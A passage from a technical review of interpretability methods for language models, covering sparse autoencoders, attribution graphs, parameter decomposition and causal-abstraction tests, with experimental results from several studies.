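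The table gives results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means its answers did not depend on gender. The last column shows the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
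|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without 55 random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Without 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Without the 55 latents judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Patching reduced the search to 67 latents, and a person could then use their labels to choose which to remove, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Removing neurons worked less well, even when the researchers used such examples to choose them, because the neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to detect profession. Choosing latents by label also worked better than choosing them by effect size. Removing the 55 latents with the largest measured effect on gender gave an accuracy of only 62.9% on the worst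 group.

This result required both methods, but a person had to connect them by judging which latents were relevant. Marks and colleagues warn that such labels may vary between annotators, and no theory of patching or of SAEs determined in advance which 55 latents to remove.

### From latents to attribution graphs

SAE latents are hard to connect into a circuit because an MLP block sits between a latent at one layer and a latent at the next, and the block's response to the first latent depends on everything else in the hidden vector. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced SAEs with transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder's latents replace the block's non-linear step, so if attention stays fixed, one latent affects the input of a later one in proportion to its activity. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global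 Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* used SAEs and transcoders together in GPT-2 small for the same reason, and its pipeline needs no linear approximation to compute each component's effect.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the hidden vector at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They trained them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

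1. They replace every MLP block's output with the transcoder's reconstruction. The result is a replacement model.
2. For the prompt in question, they add back the reconstruction errors and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values. Like a network with an SAE spliced into it, this local replacement model gives exactly the original output.
3. They compute an edge from each active latent to each later one, equal to the first latent's activity times a weight. A latent with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The edges into a latent add up to its input before its activation threshold.
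4. They prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which lowers the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They change groups of latents in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

Without the corrections in step 2, the replacement model is much less accurate. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were moderately hard, meaning that the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The corrections guarantee a match, so evidence that the two models work in the same way has to come from step 5.

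One graph shows how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some latents track the last digits, including a group that activates when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Others track the approximate size of the sum, about 92, and the two kinds together produce 95. The graph contains no carry variable, which is consistent with the suspicion that Llama adds without one, although the models differ.

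Ameisen and colleagues then set the latents for the 6 to the negative of their usual values. Haiku answered 98, keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, negating the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path each change would disrupt but was not precise enough to predict the answer.

### How often the checks agree

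For many pairs of latents, Ameisen and colleagues also compared how much the first influenced the second in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. A latent's total influence on the output in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activity or its direct edge to the output did. This is the best evidence so far that a learned dictionary can help predict the effects of patches.

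The predictions get worse further from the intervention. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 leaves an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however the prediction is rescaled, so the predicted change was nearly the right size at this distance, and most of the error was in its direction. Over further layers the errors compounded, and the predicted sizes became very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the MLP outputs better, made somewhat worse predictions here.

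The individual case studies were easier tests to pass. The researchers usually changed several latents together, checked only the direction of the effect, and reported the layer where the intervention worked best. They also held attention fixed during interventions, as in the graph, so the tests could not detect effects that pass through changes in attention. Reversing a latent's sign is a stronger change than any interchange intervention can make.

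Reconstruction errors account for a substantial share of the computation. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens and 39% to errors, which are themselves unexplained. The graph scored 0.80 on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node whose most important inputs are latents or tokens. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the same prompt gave 37% from tokens and 63% from errors. The share from errors can be far larger on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

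A graph of active latents also omits latents whose inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for declining to answer, which other latents suppress when a question mentions someone the model has learned about. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Interchange interventions start from the same kind of comparison, which decomposing a single prompt does not provide.

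The researchers say they decompose the network, describe its parts, trace how the parts interact and validate the result, which is close to the complementary-stages view. Public software divides the work in the same way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building the graphs on open models, and the documentation of *circuit-tracer* lists attribution and intervention as separate functions, with intervention used to validate attribution. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive viewer, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

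### Whether discovery scores predict effects

Attribution graphs identify important latents using the network's gradients. Many researchers use a simpler method. They score each latent by how closely its activity tracks a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then intervene on those with high scores. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask whether such scores predict the intervention's effect.

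They prove that in general the scores do not determine even the direction of the effect. Suppose every observed hidden vector has the form (t, 0), and the network's output is t + cy, where y is the second entry. Because y is 0 for every observed prompt, the value of c does not affect the observed outputs, the correlations, or any SAE trained on these vectors. Yet raising y by 1 changes the output by c, which could be 5 or −5. The general theorem is that if an edit's average is not a combination of the differences between observed hidden vectors, the observations are consistent with an effect of any size and either sign.

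The theorem limits only what researchers can infer from observations, because those who have the network can calculate c from its gradient. With enough varied prompts, the differences might also cover every direction. But in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group had at most 11 evaluation prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most 10 dimensions. Nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those dimensions.

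Using more prompts would not make the scores reliable, however. Correlations are commonly turned into predictions by fitting a line that relates the output to a latent's activity, and the slope of this line can be wrong for three reasons. First, the output may depend nonlinearly on the latent, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at any one prompt. Second, other parts of the hidden vector may vary with the latent in ordinary text but stay fixed in the experiment. Third, when the edit is an ablation, its size varies between prompts, and the network's sensitivity to the edit may vary with it. Guo and colleagues prove that these three factors exactly account for the gap between the predicted and measured effects.

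In four language models, editing a latent that a statistical importance test had selected typically had a local effect only 3% to 5% as large as the fitted line implied. Curvature and omitted parts of the hidden vector each contributed a typical error of roughly half the fitted slope or more. Predictions from gradients almost exactly matched the effects of small edits. For almost all latents, they were still more accurate than the line when the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed activity. At five times that activity, the strength Mueller, Lee and colleagues used in their steering experiment, most gradient predictions were off by more than half.

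For ablations that had some effect, gradients predicted its sign 91% to 97% of the time, and the fitted line did so 17% to 35% of the time. The line scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It used only a latent's activity at the last token position, and many latents were active only at earlier positions.

The choice of method also affects which latents a researcher would study. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task. The latent with the largest measured effect ranked first by gradient in 16 combinations, by the importance test in three and by the fitted line in one. On held-out prompts, ablating sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation. Results against the importance test were less consistent, and in Gemma-2-2B the sets chosen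 by that test had larger effects on average.

The gradient prediction is attribution patching, so its success in predicting the effects of patches is unsurprising. The failure of the other scores is more informative, because it shows that the code an SAE assigns to ordinary text, combined with the model's outputs on that text, did not predict those effects well. The SAE provided a direction to edit, and the information about the effect of editing it came from the later layers.

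### Better predictions of latents, worse predictions of behaviour

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a case in which predicting latents more accurately led to worse predictions of the output. This is the opposite of what should happen if latents are the variables through which one layer affects the next.

The study concerns TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. Suppose such an SAE keeps the two latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to 0, and its first three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9. Ablating a latent at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.9 and raises the third to 3. The second latent then drops from 3 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 3, although no score moved by more than 0.1. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it wrongly predicts 2.9 for the second latent and 0 for the third.

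These swaps are common. On five public pairs of SAEs, ablating one latent changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Latents that entered or left the selection then accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in the code. Li therefore proposed adding the predicted changes to all the scores and selecting again. On a Pythia-70M pair whose SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 latents, this reduced the median relative error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121.

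Li then wrote the predicted latents back into the model and ran the later layers on a subject-verb agreement task. Over 4,893 ablations, the resulting change in logit difference was off from the true change by an average of 0.285 with reselection and 0.146 without it. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, so the latents predicted with reselection, although more accurate, gave a worse estimate of the logit difference than predicting no change.

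The reconstruction error explains why. In the example, swapping the second and third latents changes the decoded vector by 3v₃ − 3v₂. If the two directions are perpendicular, this change has length √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, even if the hidden vector has barely moved. The decoded latents, offset and error must add up to the hidden vector, so the error must change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's patch kept the error at its old value, so the later layers received the large change without the error change that cancels most of it. Even a perfect prediction of the latents would have had this problem. In the public TopK SAEs, the decoded change from entering and leaving latents was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the actual change in the hidden vector.

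Latents at a later layer can be misleading when used to explain how an earlier change reached the output. The reconstruction error at that layer also responds to the change, and it can offset much of the latents' apparent effect. When it does, an explanation that lists only the latents is right about the intermediate step but wrong about the behaviour. This problem doesn't affect studies that edit one latent directly and hold the error fixed.

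Another experiment by Li supports the same conclusion. Li compared two ways to predict latents two layers later. One decodes the predicted latents at the middle layer and continues from there, and the other follows the hidden vector through both layers without decoding. Decoding gave a relative error of 0.884 with the standard method and 0.999 with reselection, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Following the hidden vector gave 0.053. In this test, the middle latents lost almost all the information needed to predict the next step.

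The patching result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. The jumps are partly due to the TopK rule, because a ReLU latent can grow smoothly from zero. In a ReLU pair, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change, and the standard prediction had an error of 0.075 without reselection. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation threshold, at which a latent can also jump, but Li did not test SAEs or transcoders of that type.

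Li's data also suggest that SAEs from different random seeds share structure that one-to-one matching misses. Writing each latent as a combination of several latents from another seed's SAE reconstructed 57% of the attribution graph, measured by squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. For one SAE's active latents alone, the share was 85%, but it fell to 47% when the other SAE could contribute only its own active latents. Most of that loss came from excluding latents just below the cutoff for being active. Two SAEs can therefore capture much of the same structure while activating different latents on the same text, so graphs that show only active latents exaggerate the difference between them.

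### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

SAEs can also support causal abstraction without edits to their latents. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start with a causal model that matches a network only part of the time. They run interchange interventions between many pairs of inputs and link two inputs if patches in both directions give the results the causal model predicts. They then search for a large group with at least 98% of the possible links and train a classifier, often on SAE latents, to predict which new inputs belong to it.

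They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (A and B) or C, where each letter is a true-or-false comparison between parts of the input. Using DAS, they found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true, and patches within each group usually worked. This would be expected if the place held only C, because C determines the answer when "A and B" is false, and the answer is always true otherwise.

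The score also fits this explanation. If the place holds only C, the prediction fails when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". Each comparison is true half the time, so this happens in 0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 19% of pairs, and the accuracy is 81%. Li and colleagues then separated A from B by repeating the procedure on "A and B", so they recovered the whole algorithm starting from only its output.

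In a second task, Gemma-2-2B had to recall facts from a list of ten, such as who filled a cup. In the causal model, Gemma finds the answer by its position in the list. This held for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed in between. A classifier given only the position selected new inputs on which 90% of interventions succeeded, while one given SAE latents reached 98%. The latents therefore carried information beyond position about where the causal model holds. But the comparison is with position, a single hand-labelled number, so it doesn't show that the SAE was more useful than the hidden vector it was trained on.

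The third test used *RAVEL*'s task of changing the language that Llama 3.1 8B associates with a city while leaving the city's other attributes alone. The version of DAS that trains on both goals was only 14.3% accurate. Dividing the inputs revealed one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. Within each group, though, the source and base usually share a language, so a patch can succeed without changing the answer, and the subspace had not captured language in general. A classifier using SAE latents predicted the groups with 90% accuracy, but the descriptions of its most important latents were only loosely related to the languages. Li and colleagues learned what the groups had in common by looking at the cities in them.

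## Methods that join feature learning with causal tests

In the studies described so far, researchers finished training the SAE before they patched anything. Some newer methods combine the two steps, often by including a measure of causal effect in the training objective. A method that fully combined them would find its units without labels, and researchers could change each unit separately and predict the effect. Of the five attempts below, parameter decomposition comes closest, but only in small models.

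### Training on the network's output

The simplest change is to train the SAE on the language model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the reconstruction ĥ in place of the hidden vector h, let the later layers run with their weights frozen, and minimised

loss = KL(output with ĥ, original output) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

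The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The sparsity penalty comes from ordinary SAEs. The new KL term keeps training from assigning latents to patterns that the later layers don't use.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end one each raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.145, but the ordinary SAE used 69 active latents per token, compared with 28 for the end-to-end one. End-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

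A less obvious drawback of the end-to-end SAE was that it made the hidden vectors at later layers differ much more from the original ones, although the output was about as accurate. The latents also changed a lot from one random seed to another.

The three-unit network from the dispute over DAS shows how this can happen. It computes h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose x is positive and an SAE has one latent with a direction of length one. An ordinary SAE has to write along (1, 0, 1)/√2, with activity 1.41x, to reconstruct h. If the SAE only has to preserve the output, the latent can write along (0, 2, 1)/√5 instead, with activity 0.45x. The later layer then receives (0, 0.4x, 0.2x) and returns 0.8x + 0.2x = x. The output is exactly right and the sparsity penalty is lower, but four fifths of the output comes through the second unit, which is always zero in the original network.

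*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version that enforces sparsity with a TopK rule, so its loss contains only the KL term. In the example, every direction that can move the output upwards would then do equally well, so training runs with different seeds could differ even more in the directions they learn.

Braun and colleagues kept the computation in later layers closer to the original model's by adding the reconstruction errors at all those layers to the SAE's training loss. The resulting SAE used an average of 37 active latents per token and raised the model's prediction loss by 0.125. It preserved the model's later activations nearly as accurately as an ordinary SAE did, and it learned similar latents across random seeds. At similar sparsity, descriptions of its latents scored as well as descriptions of an ordinary SAE's latents.

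Both versions always insert the whole reconstruction. Training never changes one latent while holding the others fixed, so it gives no particular reason to expect that swapping a single latent will have a clean effect.

### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition does build separate edits into training, but it divides the network's weights rather than its hidden vectors. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

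W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads its input along v and writes the result along u. As with SAE latents, there can be more subcomponents than dimensions. Training repeats four steps:

1. Small auxiliary networks give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 can lose any fraction of its strength.
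3. The network runs with these altered weights, and the loss penalises any change in its output.
4. Further terms penalise high importances and any gap between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights.

The penalty on importance serves the same purpose as the sparsity penalty in an SAE, and the random reductions are partial ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey describe the method as one that searches for causal mediators and also learns where to intervene.

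Ablating mechanisms in random combinations discourages the splitting that makes an SAE's latents depend on its size. Suppose the network has one mechanism of strength 1, and training replaces it with two full-strength copies, one for sentences about cats and one for sentences about dogs. An SAE could do this without penalty, because the dog latent would be zero in a sentence about cats. With random ablation, the dog copy is treated as unimportant in that sentence but keeps a random share of its strength, so the total varies between 1 and 2 and the output is wrong.

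The same rule resolves some of the cases in which patching one component at a time gives misleading results. If an answer requires two subcomponents, both count as important. If either is enough, at least one must count, but the objective doesn't determine which, so the result could differ between training runs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledge that a subcomponent can count as important even when the network would compensate for its loss.

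The method worked well on toy networks. In one that stores five features as a pentagon, it recovered all five directions with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right lengths. In another, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, an earlier form of parameter decomposition had divided the output weights into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. The new method found a single block that the network uses for every input, and its developers now attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. The objective therefore affected what researchers concluded about the mechanism, even in a network built for study.

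### Parameter decomposition in a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a successor to this method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training now includes adversarial ablations as well as random ones. A search looks for the ablations that damage the output most within the limits set by the subcomponents' importances. Another new loss term discourages subcomponents from being important on many inputs. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 are active at a typical token position.

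It also treats the leftover weights more strictly than a spliced network treats an SAE's reconstruction error. The leftover weights always have importance zero, so training ablates them too, and a decomposition that left all the weights as leftover would fail immediately.

The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With only the subcomponents that have some importance, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12% of its training compute. Random ablation gives a loss of 2.84. Adversarial ablation gives worse results, with a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, so some combinations of subcomponents rated unimportant strongly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think higher robustness is achievable but don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit faint interference from otherwise idle circuits.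 They don't know how much robustness is enough.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, their new method raised the prediction loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained for. Some of the gain therefore comes from training on the output, as is done with end-to-end SAEs. Their result on splitting is stronger. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

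Some subcomponents are also better units to intervene on than single attention heads. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token, so ordinary patching of one head at a time would show only part of this behaviour. A single subcomponent of the layer's query weights, which help decide where the heads attend, spans all the heads. Ablating it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

In one test of prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote a subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but it also disturbed the model's predictions on other text. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to the weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions less than the hand edit did on nearby text, but more on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed predictions less on both. They acknowledge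 that they picked the emoticon case because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, rather than from changes made inside the network. Comparing the two texts removes what they share, much as an interchange intervention does with a base and a source input.

An ordinary SAE may merge the sentiment direction a and the topic direction b if sentiment and topic always change together. If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences between their hidden vectors lie along a alone or b alone, and a merged latent can't represent either. Joshi and colleagues report a guarantee that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If every pair changes both sentiment and topic, the guarantee no longer ensures that the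 method separates them.

The method requires paired data. Nobody has to label the concepts, but the pairs have to contain the right variety. The guarantee covers what the hidden vectors represent, not whether later layers use a concept. In the steering tests by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, the combined side effects of these autoencoders' latents generally exceeded the intended effect.

### Subspaces with an exact inverse

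Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, observe that many features exclude each other. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". They propose that a network represents such mutually exclusive features in one subspace, where they may overlap, and keeps unrelated groups of features in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then act like a variable whose possible values are the features in it.

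Their method learns an orthogonal matrix R, as DAS does, but doesn't need a hypothesised algorithm or labels. It divides the rotated coordinates into groups and minimises the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each group.

Suppose three alternative features lie in a horizontal plane, two others lie along the vertical axis, and each hidden vector combines one feature from each set. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the vectors fall on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. Projected onto a vertical plane, which mixes the two sets, they would spread out and the distances between neighbours would grow. The method chooses the sizes of the subspaces by starting with small ones and merging any two that still share too much information.

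Because R is orthogonal, swapping a subspace is as exact as in DAS. Treating each subspace as one unit avoids the problem of having more latents than dimensions, since a subspace can hold many overlapping features. The objective does not include effects on the output, so patching serves only as a check.

Huang and Hahn ran that check on five pieces of information, such as the previous token, whose locations in GPT-2 small were known from earlier circuit studies. They patched each subspace in turn and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones.

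The lead over SAE latents depends on how the score is calculated. The 0.71 averages three versions of the score, two of which correct for a subspace's dimension or variance. Without these corrections, the averages are 0.69 and 0.68. Some correction is reasonable, since a subspace that holds most of the dimensions will naturally have most of the effect. But the results also come from the best of several settings. And a high score shows only that the effect is concentrated, which could be true even of a subspace that holds several variables.

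A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to a separate edit with a predictable result. The prompt contains the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete. The model copies "Literature" about 60% of the time and otherwise tends to recall "Physics". Two kinds of source input each disable one of these routes. Using an invented name in both sentences leaves no fact to recall, while using one in only the first sentence leaves nothing to copy.

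When the source disabled recall, swapping a subspace of 256 of the model's 1,536 dimensions made the model always repeat the claim. Swapping the same subspace didn't change how often the model gave recalled answers when the source disabled copying. Another subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mainly affected either recall or copying. The detailed circuits in these models are unknown, so patching can't confirm what each subspace does. Huang and Hahn's method could also miss a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, because they began with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions.

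### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, group a model's possible answers to one prompt instead of dividing its hidden vectors. They sampled 500 answers from the language model Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions, then represented each answer with two vectors. The first encodes the answer's meaning and comes from a separate model. The second records how much each transcoder latent active on the prompt contributed to the answer, which they estimated from gradients, as in attribution patching.

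The method then groups the answers to minimise

H + β₁ × (spread of meanings within groups) + β₂ × (spread of contributions within groups),

where H is lower when there are fewer or less even groups. The transcoder supplies the units, and the gradients supply an estimate of their effects.

The broadest grouping sorted answers to a question about who sang a song into three styles. One group named a solo artist, another described a band at length, and a third used less formatting. The artists' names varied widely within each group, so a researcher studying one chosen answer might have mistaken a mechanism that controls style for one that recalls the singer.

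To test the groups, Cho and colleagues changed the activity of the 5 or 10 latents that contributed most to a representative answer. The correlation between the strength of the change and the shift towards that group's answers was 0.20 to 0.39 across settings. It was 0.10 to 0.23 when they used a random answer from the same group, and close to zero for groups based on meaning alone.

Gradients predict equal and opposite effects from weakening and strengthening the latents. In one setting, changes of a tenth moved the group's score by −0.17 and +0.19, close to that prediction. Removing the positive contributors and doubling the negative ones moved it by −1.75, while the opposite change moved it by only +0.45. The groups help predict the direction of an effect, but its size is predictable only for small changes. Cho and colleagues caution that a successful intervention doesn't show they have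 found the only relevant latents.

### What the objectives can and cannot train

The table shows the largest model in the tests described here. For sparse shift autoencoders, that is the model Mueller, Lee and colleagues used.

| Method | Labels needed | Invertible | Output effect in the loss | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | None | No | Yes, for the whole reconstruction | GPT-2 small |
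| Parameter decomposition | None | Parts and remainder sum exactly to the weights | Yes, under ablation | 67 million parameters |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Paired inputs, no concept labels | No, it represents only what varies | No | Gemma-2-2B |
| Unsupervised subspaces | None | Yes | No | Gemma-2-2B |
| Grouping by meaning and mechanism | None, but needs a trained transcoder and meaning model | No | Yes, estimated from gradients | Qwen3-8B |

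The objectives differ in how much theoretical support they have. Sparse shift autoencoders are based on an identifiability theorem, but the theorem involves no intervention on the network. The objective for the subspace search follows from a hypothesis about feature groups, which the method's developers support with a heuristic argument. The objectives for end-to-end SAEs and for grouping answers combine separate terms with adjustable weights.

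Parameter decomposition combines finding units and intervening on them in one definition, which requires every subset of parts that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. Its loss still has five weighted terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is. It also isn't an application of causal abstraction, because its definition concerns ablating parts, while causal abstraction requires a variable to take the right value when a researcher swaps it.

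Ablation is well suited to training without labels because the correct result is known in advance. Removing an unimportant part should leave the output unchanged. A swap that is supposed to change the answer has no such target. If a researcher copies one subspace from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Rome, they need a hypothesis about what the subspace holds to judge whether the network's output is correct. DAS gets its targets from an algorithm written by a person.

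An unsupervised method could still favour units that have small, consistent or easily described effects when swapped, but these criteria do not follow from the network's behaviour.
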